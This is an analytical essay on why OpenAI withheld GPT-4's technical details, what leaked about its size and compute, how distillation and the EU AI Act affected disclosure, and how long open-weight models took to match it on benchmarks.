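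Sutskever was less careful about what should stay secret. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied that "we were wrong" and that open-sourcing very powerful AI "is a bad idea". His example at Stanford also concerned open-sourcing. The term usually refers to releasing a model's weights or code, but the report's critics were asking for a description. The safety case against releasing weights is fairly direct, because anyone who downloads them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Publishing a parameter count can do harm only if it helps somebody build a comparable model, or build one sooner, which takes a great deal of money and many chips.

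Both reasons in the report therefore depend on the assumption that disclosure would help other developers catch up faster. If it would not, secrecy does little to protect OpenAI's lead or to prevent misuse by other developers or a race among them. Secrecy might still make the model harder to attack through the public service, but Sutskever did not make that argument in any of the three interviews. The report gives no evidence for the assumption. The nearest estimates are for GPT-3, whose published training settings Rethink Priorities valued at about 8% of a replicator's compute. OpenAI withheld far more about GPT-4 than those settings, so its assumption could still be right.

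Sutskever's remark about how hard GPT-4 was to build can support either side. Publishing the details would have given a lot away if most of the difficulty lay in choices that fit on a page, such as the architecture or the data mixture, but less if it lay in the work of a large team over a long period, since competitors would have had to do most of that work anyway. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend), told Kahn that OpenAI had an advantage in the feedback from ChatGPT's users, which had gone into GPT-4. A competitor without a popular product could not have collected that feedback, however much OpenAI published.

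### The question of copyright

Some observers suspected a third motive, which was to avoid copyright lawsuits. OpenAI had trained earlier GPT models partly on text from the web, which probably included copyrighted works. By March 2023, artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators, and a published list of GPT-4's training sources could have helped people sue OpenAI as well.

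Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was one reason for withholding the training data. "My view of this is that training data is technology," Sutskever replied, adding that OpenAI kept it secret for "pretty much the same reason" it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

The first answer is plausible, because choosing and filtering text is skilled work and a competitor would benefit from seeing the result. But neither that answer nor the silence on pirated material rules out a legal motive. Fear of lawsuits could explain why OpenAI said so little about its sources, though not why it withheld the parameter count or the list of chips, which would be of little use to a copyright holder. It is also the only proposed motive that would give OpenAI a reason for secrecy even if disclosure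 did not help its rivals.

### The critics

Within hours of the launch, Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data company Nomic AI, complained in a thread that OpenAI was disclosing nothing about the contents of the training set. He later reposted the thread in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023). He told Vincent that users need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car whose makers had never trained it in snow.

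OpenAI could answer that testing finds such failures more directly than a list of sources would. It had more than 50 outside experts probe the model for dangerous behaviour, and it released Evals, its software for running tests, so that others could look for weaknesses. This is a fair reply, but testers also need to know what is in the training data, because a model that has already seen the questions will score too well. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. It also found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions, so it ran a version of each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Outsiders had to trust these checks, since only OpenAI could search the training data.

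Researchers also complained about the effect on science. Anna Rogers, whose essay Willison quotes in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, argued that nobody can meaningfully study a closed model, and proposed that reviewers should not require comparisons with systems that are not open and reasonably reproducible. In a tweet quoted in VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research*, David Picard of the École des Ponts ParisTech objected to the label "technical report" for a document that in his view contained no technical information. Picard was exaggerating, since the report includes scaling results and an account of post-training, but it contains almost no technical information about pre-training.

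William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of a widely used open-source tool for training models, accepted that a company has every right to keep secrets but objected to the precedent. He asked how researchers elsewhere could propose a fix if GPT-4 went wrong and they didn't know how it worked. Sutskever partly conceded this when he told Vincent that there was "merit" in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards, and that more study would be good. He responded that OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access to its systems. Access lets researchers show that a model fails, but they also need the withheld details to trace the failure to the training data or the method.

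Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, attacked the competitive reason. In a tweet quoted in Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 is closed source and shrouded in secrecy*, he wrote that OpenAI was not doing anything that others with the resources could not do, and was "just protecting their place in the market". Sutskever would hardly have disputed that OpenAI was protecting its position. Riedl's claim that others could do the same work, if true, weakens both the case for secrecy and the complaint that secrecy holds the field back, since competitors who can build the same thing unaided lose little time when OpenAI withholds details.

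Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that concerns about the concentration of power were also valid. She said that individual companies should not be making these decisions, and that independent third parties should have a larger role in examining the risks of particular models. Her proposal is stronger than the others because an inspector can learn a model's size and data sources without passing them on, so the proposal does not depend on how much disclosure would help competitors.

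Sutskever predicted that within a few years everyone would find open-sourcing AI obviously unwise. That has not happened even at OpenAI, where Altman said in 2025 that the company had been on the wrong side of history on the subject.

### Disclosure since 2023

Google followed OpenAI's example two months later. In 2022 it had published the size of PaLM, 540 billion parameters, and the number of tokens it was trained on, 780 billion. The PaLM 2 technical report, published in May 2023, withheld the model sizes and the details of the architecture. It disclosed that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but used more training compute. It also included scaling experiments that agreed with the Chinchilla finding that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. Labs trying to catch up could learn the direction of Google's strategy from the report, but not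 the exact numbers. Five months earlier, Cottier had forecast that several companies, including Google, would publish less.

In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the average developer scored 37 out of 100 and OpenAI scored 48. The average rose to 58 in May 2024, partly because the researchers now asked companies to submit information themselves, and some disclosed things for the first time. OpenAI's score rose only to 49, and the index records no new disclosure from it on training data or compute. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to about 41 and OpenAI's score to 35. The researchers had replaced many of the questions and added new companies, so the fall does not reflect companies' behaviour alone. They found companies especially secretive about training data and training compute, both of which OpenAI had withheld in 2023.

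Developers that release their weights did not score higher as a group. In December 2025 DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, all below OpenAI, while IBM, which also releases open models, scored highest with 95. The index covers much besides the training method, including labour conditions and how people use the models, so the scores are a poor guide to how easily someone could reproduce a model. DeepSeek scored low even though it has published detailed papers on its architectures and training.

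OpenAI has not returned to its founding promise. None of the five principles Altman set out for the company in April 2026 commits it to publishing research, though he promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change. The Charter also expected sharing safety research to become more important, and OpenAI has done some of this. *Hello World* introduced a blog for early alignment work that the company would not otherwise have published.

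In the European Union, developers no longer decide entirely for themselves. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required those who offer general-purpose models there to keep technical documentation and to give it to regulators on request. The list of contents covers most of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report:

- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the training method and the main design choices, with the reasons for them;
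- the type and origin of the data, and how the developer selected and filtered it;
- the compute and time that training took, and the energy it used.

Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

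The public gets much less. A developer must publish a summary of its training content, using a form that the Commission issued in July 2025. Developers report the amount of text only in broad ranges. One range runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, so GPT-3's 300 billion would fall in the same range as a training set thirty times larger. Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, but the Act does not require them to publish it, and it protects trade secrets in the documentation that regulators receive. Regulators can therefore obtain the kind of detail that OpenAI said in 2023 it planned to share with third parties of its choosing, without much of it reaching competitors.

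## What became known about GPT-4 anyway

Outsiders learned about GPT-4 in two ways. People with sources inside the industry published figures for its size and training, mostly within four months of its release. Developers could also ask GPT-4 questions through OpenAI's service and train their own models on the answers.

### The leaked architecture

Word of GPT-4's design was spreading before its release. In January 2023, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, promised in *The AI Brick Wall* to identify the techniques GPT-4 would use to get past the cost of scaling dense models. In March, Semafor reported that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters. In June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said it had eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning library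 PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same, and that people passed such information around but "no one wants to say it out loud". OpenAI made no statement, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

Patel and Wong (2023) published the fullest account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, on 10 July 2023. They wrote that their information came from many sources but named none. The detailed figures were for paying subscribers, but by the next day people had posted the full text online.

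In this account GPT-4 has 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. The router sends each token to two of the experts. Another 55 billion parameters, which compare tokens with one another, work on every token. The totals follow from these numbers:

16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1.83 trillion parameters

2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion parameters used per token

Patel and Wong round these to 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. Their total is close to Hotz's, but they describe twice as many experts, each half the size. The total is therefore better supported than the division into experts, although the totals would also agree if both accounts came from the same rumour.

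In the table, "confirmed" means that OpenAI disclosed the item, "reported" means that someone outside OpenAI claimed to know it, and "guessed" means that people only suspected it.

| Item | Best available answer | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| General design | Transformer that predicts the next token | confirmed |
| End of pre-training | August 2022 | confirmed |
| Owner of the hardware | Microsoft | confirmed |
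| Mixture of experts | yes | reported, by several people |
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion | reported |
| Number of experts | 16 (Patel and Wong) or 8 (Hotz) | reported, with disagreement |
| Parameters used per token | about 280 billion | reported |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion, counting repeats | reported |
| Chips and time | about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90–100 days | reported |
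| Training compute | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | calculated, probably from reported figures |
| Particular data sources | Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, textbooks | guessed |

Outsiders could partly check the claim that GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters for each token from how fast it answered. To produce a token, the chips have to read every parameter they use from memory. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 trillion bytes. An Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100, reads about 3 trillion bytes a second, so a server with eight of them could read a dense model of that size about 12 times a second. Patel and Wong aimed for about 33 tokens a second, enough for the fastest readers, and put the limit for a dense model on such a server at around 300 billion parameters. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on the older A100s, for $0.06 per thousand tokens. If GPT-4 has more than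 a trillion parameters, it almost certainly doesn't use them all for each token. Its speed doesn't show that it is that large, though, because a dense model with 250 billion parameters could have answered just as quickly.

Nvidia came close to confirming the size. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the company's conference in March 2024 that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. He also compared generations of chips by how long they would take to train a 1.8-trillion-parameter GPT mixture-of-experts model, which he said had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 A100s. Nvidia made those chips and may well have known how OpenAI used them. But the same numbers had been public for eight months, and "apparently" could mean that Huang had read them in the press.

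The leaked account and coverage of it also contain mistakes. Patel and Wong wrote that producing one token takes 560 trillion operations, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion. The Decoder listed RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, among GPT-4's training data, but Patel and Wong had mentioned it only to show how much good text the web contains. RefinedWeb's makers did not publish it until 2023, after GPT-4's pre-training had ended. Neither mistake affects the main figures.

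Patel and Wong also drew a doubtful conclusion from the token count. The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, with ordinary text used twice and code four times. Patel and Wong took the repeats as a sign that OpenAI had run short of good text, and wrote that GPT-4 should have had twice as many tokens under the Chinchilla formula. But DeepMind fitted that formula to dense models, and for a mixture of experts the result depends on which parameters are counted. GPT-4 would have had about 7 training tokens for each of its parameters, well below Chinchilla's ratio of about 20. Counting only the parameters used for each token, it would have had about 47, which is more than enough by the same formula.

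### How far the compute estimates are independent

The reported figures give an estimate of GPT-4's training compute through the rule C ≈ 6ND, with N as the parameters used per token:

6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI puts it at 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 67 times the compute for GPT-3. It reached this number from the training hardware and the length of the run, without using parameters or tokens. The calculation multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve (the utilisation) and the training time. With 25,000 A100s, 312 trillion operations a second, 34% utilisation and 95 days, it comes to

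25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10⁶ seconds) = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two methods probably share a source, so they are weaker evidence for each other than independent methods would be. *Compute-intensive models*, a table that matches Epoch AI's database, lists the hardware as 25,000 A100s. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives Epoch AI's figure for the length of the run as 90 to 100 days. Patel and Wong had published both figures in 2023. The table also cites SemiAnalysis for the size of GPT-4's dataset, with a note that OpenAI has not verified it.

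That doesn't quite prove the compute estimate rests on the leak, since the table lists it only as a rough estimate from public information. People also attributed a count of 25,000 chips to an investment bank's research note, so SemiAnalysis may not have been the only source for it (though the bank's analysts could have heard the same rumour). But it is safest to assume that 2.2 and 2.1 agree because both come from the same account of GPT-4.

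The figures in the leak aren't independent of each other either. Patel and Wong give the total compute as 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly what the rule yields for 277 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. They give the utilisation as 32% to 36%. Reaching that total on 25,000 A100s would require 35% utilisation over 90 days, or 32% over 100 days. They seem to have calculated the utilisation from the other figures, without a source for it.

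The division provides a weak check. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation at 30% to 50%, and someone who invented a model size and a cluster size separately could easily have ended up with 5% or 150%. Patel and Wong attribute the low end of the range to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to keep restarting the run from saved copies.

There is little evidence from outside the leak. The start-up Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. It had reported using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the preceding model, and if Inflection-2.5 took the same amount, GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This fits the leak well, but Inflection was a competitor and may have got its figure for GPT-4 from the same article as everyone else.

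Another way to estimate a model's compute is from its test scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to compute, using models whose compute is known, and then uses the curve to estimate the compute of models whose developers haven't disclosed it. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In an interview with Filan (2024), published as *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that for a model like GPT-4 he relied on leaks, unconfirmed rumours and comparisons of this kind. Filan objected that a model at the frontier has no equals to compare it with. Sevilla replied that for Google's Gemini Ultra, an extrapolation from benchmarks had roughly agreed with an estimate based on a guess about Google's hardware, but he conceded that the result could still be off by a factor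 of five.

The table that matches Epoch AI's database gives a similarly wide range for GPT-4, from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 90% confidence. The range is still useful to a competitor planning a budget, because its lower end is 26 times GPT-3's compute. That rules out the possibility that OpenAI got GPT-4 mainly through a clever trick with a small model.

The cost estimates share this uncertainty. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final run cost $40 million, including energy and the value the chips lost during use, and that buying the hardware cost $800 million. Its figures imply a price of about $30,600 per A100, including a share of the server and network, so $800 million would buy about 26,000 chips. The paper therefore also seems to assume a cluster of about 25,000. For all of GPT-4's development, including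 experiments, it estimates $90 million in hardware costs alone.

Several later estimates use GPT-4 as a reference point. xAI said it trained Grok-2 with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and the database table's estimate for Grok-2 is based partly on that statement. If the leaked GPT-4 figures are wrong, some of what outsiders believe about other closed models is also wrong.

Patel and Wong thought the leak showed that OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture closed because others could replicate it. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and at least five other companies to match GPT-4 in the near term. They estimated that a developer could repeat the pre-training in about 55 days on 8,192 H100s, for $21.5 million at rental prices, and that many firms would have the chips by the end of 2023. They based this forecast on compute and assumed that a company with the chips and an outline of the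 design could manage the rest.

The leaked outline was of limited use to competitors. Google had published work on mixture-of-experts language models before GPT-4, so the technique was not new to them. They did learn that OpenAI had apparently made it work at this scale with only 16 experts, even though researchers had found lower loss with 64 or more. According to Patel and Wong, OpenAI chose fewer because a model with many experts is harder to train and to serve. A developer that trusted the source could skip some experiments. It could also choose a different design, as Meta did when it made Llama 3.1 405B a dense model.

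### Training on GPT-4's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer who owns both models can train the weaker one on the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to every possible next token. GPT-4 customers in early 2023 saw only the text of its answers, which carries much less information, but they could buy a lot of it.

In April 2023, weeks after GPT-4's release, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft had it answer 52,000 instructions and used the answers to train LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released to researchers in February. They described the work in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*. Other groups did the same with ChatGPT's answers, and some of the resulting models seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT after training that cost a few hundred dollars.

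*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and colleagues, tested that impression. They imitated ChatGPT rather than GPT-4, using base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The results surprised them at first, because crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

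Then they ran automatic tests of particular abilities, and most of the gain disappeared. On tasks that the imitation data did not cover heavily, the models closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style, persona and way of following instructions, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The crowd workers had apparently been rating confidence and tidy formatting. More imitation data did little to improve the weaker abilities, but a larger base model helped.

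The amounts of text partly explain this. Meta had trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a trillion tokens, so even the largest imitation set added less than a five-thousandth to its training data. A set that small can teach a model how to phrase an answer, but it can't contain many of the facts the model lacks.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company can protect its lead by pre-training a powerful base model, because imitators don't get an equally powerful one by training on its answers. They also concluded that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's behaviour without paying people to write and rank examples. For GPT-4, this would mean that secrecy about pre-training protected OpenAI more than secrecy about post-training did. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pre-training fits with this, although nobody in the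 experiment had a base model anywhere near GPT-4's.

Later work has made the first conclusion look too strong. *Orca*, published by Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft in June 2023, describes a model trained on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, all with step-by-step explanations. The model had 13 billion parameters, the same as the largest in the imitation study. It matched ChatGPT on a set of hard reasoning problems but remained behind GPT-4. How much a model learns by imitation therefore depends on whether the data contain reasoning as well as answers, and on how much reasoning they contain.

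The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a stronger demonstration in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One with 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen family, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without using R1's solutions, it solved 47%. Distillation can therefore transfer problem-solving ability. But Qwen's developers had pre-trained that base model on far more text than Meta used for LLaMA, so the result fits the 2023 study's second conclusion, that imitation works for those who already have a good base model.

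In 2023, GPT-4's answers helped developers trying to catch up with post-training, but they still had to build a base model to train on those answers. The answers became more useful as open base models improved, which is one reason closed developers and their followers were quarrelling over distillation by 2025.

### What stayed secret

The data mixture is the largest gap in what outsiders know. Patel and Wong reported the number of tokens and repeats, but a developer also needs to know which sources the text came from, in what proportions, and how OpenAI filtered it. Suggestions that the unexplained part of the 13 trillion tokens came from Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and textbooks were speculation.

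Lawsuits have revealed a little more. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached to its complaint a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to get them, but a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage that wasn't in its training data. The examples are therefore good evidence that GPT-4 was trained on text from the Times, perhaps from copies on other sites, though they don't show how much. Elon Musk's complaint against OpenAI, filed two months later, didn't reveal GPT-4's design and objected, among other things, to OpenAI keeping it secret.

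Less is known about the training method. The leak includes the final batch size, 60 million tokens, and an outline of how OpenAI spread the model across its chips. Even Patel and Wong couldn't see how this layout avoided leaving many chips idle. The leak doesn't explain how OpenAI chose its learning rates or what its engineers did when the run kept failing. OpenAI also hasn't published the methods it used for its early prediction of GPT-4's loss.

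OpenAI was more open about post-training, but the examples and rankings that its contractors produced are still private. Patel and Wong heard of millions of rows of instruction data, some from the contractor Scale AI and some from OpenAI. They wrote that they could not find out much about the RLHF data.

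## When open models reached GPT-4's level

Open-weight models reached GPT-4's level about 16 months after its release, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Several measures support this estimate, but other reasonable choices of test, GPT-4 version and starting date give anywhere from 13 to 23 months.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers rarely run their models on the same set of tests, so a plain average would favour a model that had taken the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this with a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

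score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%, and the slope (α) sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Fitting the index means finding the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on some of the benchmarks used for each.

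Epoch AI's scale uses arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The original GPT-4 has 125.96 and Llama 3.1 405B has 129.05. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 126 and a slope of 0.1 (an invented value), GPT-4 would score 50% and the Llama model 58%.

Each score has an interval that indicates how much it depends on which test results are available. To calculate it, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random sample from its full collection of results, in which some can appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the index to each sample to see how far each model's score moves. The interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 121.5 to 134.0, much wider than the one for Llama 3.1 405B, presumably because fewer benchmark results exist for a version that OpenAI soon replaced.

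One model can be better than another even if their intervals overlap. A draw that omits many hard tests can shift all the scores in the same direction, so one model may come out ahead in nearly every draw even though both intervals are wide. Epoch AI therefore compares models within the same draw. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from which tests are drawn. If a developer had trained its model on the test questions, the score would be too high in every draw.

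### The open models of 2023 and 2024

The table lists leading open models up to July 2024, with Epoch AI's scores as of May 2026. Months count from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. Two models have no score because Epoch AI scores a model only when it has results from enough public benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
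| *GPT-4, March version* | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.96 (121.5–134.0) |
| *GPT-4, June version* | OpenAI | 13 June 2023 | 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 121.80 (119.1–125.7) |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 18 July 2023 | 4 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113.14 (109.1–116.8) |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | 6 September 2023 | 6 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 111.09 (106.8–117.3) |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI (China) | 2 November 2023 | 8 | 6.1 × 10²³ | 117.40 (114.5–121.4) |
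| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI (France) | 11 December 2023 | 9 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 117.71 (114.6–121.4) |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Alibaba | 4 February 2024 | 11 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | none |
| Command R+ | Cohere (Canada) | 4 April 2024 | 13 | not given | none |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral AI | 17 April 2024 | 13 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 121.21 (114.2–125.2) |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 18 April 2024 | 13 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 122.65 (120.5–126.6) |
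| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 14 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 124.41 (120.7–128.7) |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 7 June 2024 | 15 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.71 (122.4–129.9) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 16 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.05 (126.5–133.6) |

Open models were far behind in 2023. Llama 2 70B scored 13 points below the original GPT-4. By comparison, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored only 3 points above the original GPT-4. Most of the gap closed in the first half of 2024. The best open score rose by 8 points between Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and Qwen2-72B in June 2024.

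Compute explains only part of this. Falcon-180B used nearly five times as much compute as Llama 2 70B and still scored slightly lower. Qwen2-72B came within a quarter of a point of the original GPT-4 on about a seventh of its estimated compute, and DeepSeek-V2 came within 1.6 points on about a twentieth. By the summer of 2024, some developers evidently had much better methods than Falcon's makers had used a year earlier, although the scores alone can't show whether the improvement came from data, architecture or post-training.

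Llama 3.1 405B scored 3 points above the original GPT-4 on the ECI and about the same as GPT-4o, which was then two months old. The day after Llama's release, Mistral AI released Mistral Large 2, which scored 127.60, under a licence that forbids commercial use. In July 2024, open models trailed the best closed ones on the ECI by much less than the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, because closed models had improved little on these tests since March 2023.

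### Other measures

The 16-month figure comes from a study Epoch AI published in November 2024, led by Ben Cottier, who had earlier written the study of GPT-3's followers. According to Time, the researchers compared the benchmark results and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones overall, so GPT-4 took longer than usual to match.

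Individual benchmarks mostly agree with the study. In *LLaMa*, a set of personal notes, Matuschak estimates that an open model took about 16 months to match GPT-4 on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6% on MMLU, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The 70-billion-parameter model Meta released the same day scored 86.0%. That is roughly level with GPT-4, because chance alone produces errors of about 0.3 points on a test of about 14,000 questions, and a different way of prompting can change a score by more than that. The smaller model's ECI score of 125.52 also suggests that the two were roughly level.

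HumanEval was less useful for dating the match. Llama 3.1 405B solved 89.0% of the problems against GPT-4's 67.0%, and even the 8-billion-parameter version solved 72.6%. That version has an ECI of 115.51, below Mixtral 8x7B, so hardly anyone would call it as capable as GPT-4. The test has only 164 problems, which gives a score near GPT-4's a standard error of

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 164) ≈ 3.7 percentage points.

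The 8-billion-parameter model leads by nine problems, which could be luck. The largest model leads by 36, which is too many to be luck, but its lead may reflect general ability less than how much developers had trained models on short programming exercises by 2024.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of their tests themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. For the models of 2022 to 2024, they used GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They scaled the results so that the best on each test was 100, then averaged the four scores. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for the closed model they compared it with. The open model Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap, with a score of 86.

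It's unclear which closed model scored 75.7, because Cloutier and colleagues call it GPT-3.5 Turbo in one place and GPT-4 in another. If it was GPT-4, their result supports the 16-month figure. If it was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the result conflicts with the ECI, where Llama 3 70B was already well above both scored versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2024. The analysis is also less favorable to Llama 3.1 405B than the ECI is. GPT-4o scored 95.5. Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in September 2024, came close, and DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched it in December with 94.1.

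WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, supports both points. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, again with Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. By then, two Claude models had scored well above GPT-4 on the same test. It is therefore clearer when open models reached GPT-4 than how close they then were to the best closed models.

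Measured by training compute, open models also took 16 months to catch up. In June 2024, *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) counted 84 large downloadable models whose compute was known. Most had used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Llama 3 70B used somewhat more than a third of that estimate, and Llama 3.1 405B used 1.8 times the estimate. The comparison is uncertain because the estimate for GPT-4 has a wide range. Llama 3 70B had almost reached the low end of that range by April 2024, while even Llama 3.1 405B used less compute than the high end.

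### How the answer moves

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 after its release, and the date open models caught up shifts by three months depending on the version used for comparison. Llama 3 70B scores above the June 2023 version but below the March 2023 version. The June version scored no higher than the March version on the ECI, so it makes sense to measure the delay from March whichever version is the target. The March version is the natural target because it is the model OpenAI described in the technical report.

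| What counts as reaching GPT-4 | Open model | Months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI above the June 2023 version | Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | 13 |
| ECI above the March 2023 version | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 |
| MMLU score above 86.4% | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 |
| Training compute above 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 |
| ECI above the March version, with an unrestricted licence | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18 |
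| ECI above the March version, counted from the end of GPT-4's training | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 23 |

The first two rows differ by less than the uncertainty in the scores. The intervals of the two GPT-4 versions overlap, so the apparent decline between March and June 2023 may not be real. Llama 3 70B's score also falls within the March version's interval. For its averages, Epoch AI counts an open model as level if it wins at least 5% of the draws. Llama 3 70B would probably match both versions by that rule, which would make the lag 13 months or less.

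Small revisions could move the date too. Qwen2-72B fell 0.25 points short of the March version in June 2024. If it had matched that version, the lag would have been 15 months. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results come in, which can change scores by more than 0.25 points. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored below 141 in the October 2025 edition and 141.63 in May 2026. Revisions often move neighbouring models together, but a quarter-point margin is too small to rely on.

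The licence matters to anyone who wants to build a product, and Meta restricts some uses of its Llama models. Qwen2.5-72B, which Epoch AI classes as unrestricted, scored 129.40 in September 2024. That was slightly above Llama 3.1 405B, which used about five times as much training compute.

Counting from the end of training changes the lag the most. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in early August 2022, 218 days before releasing it. Llama 3.1 405B came out 715 days after training ended, so OpenAI had a model of this quality for about 23 and a half months before anyone could download an equal. To compare how fast the two companies worked, the lag should run from the end of one training run to the end of the other, which would make it somewhat shorter than 23 months because Meta also needed some time between training its model and releasing it.

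### Training towards the tests

All the dates in the table except the one for training compute depend on public benchmarks, and developers can raise their scores on these without making a model more useful. The crudest way is contamination, in which test questions or close copies get into the training text. The questions in MMLU and HumanEval were already public when OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4, but copies and discussions of them had up to two more years to spread across the web before Meta released Llama 3.1, so the later models were more likely to be trained on them. GPT-4's scores may also be inflated, since its training data contained some test questions.

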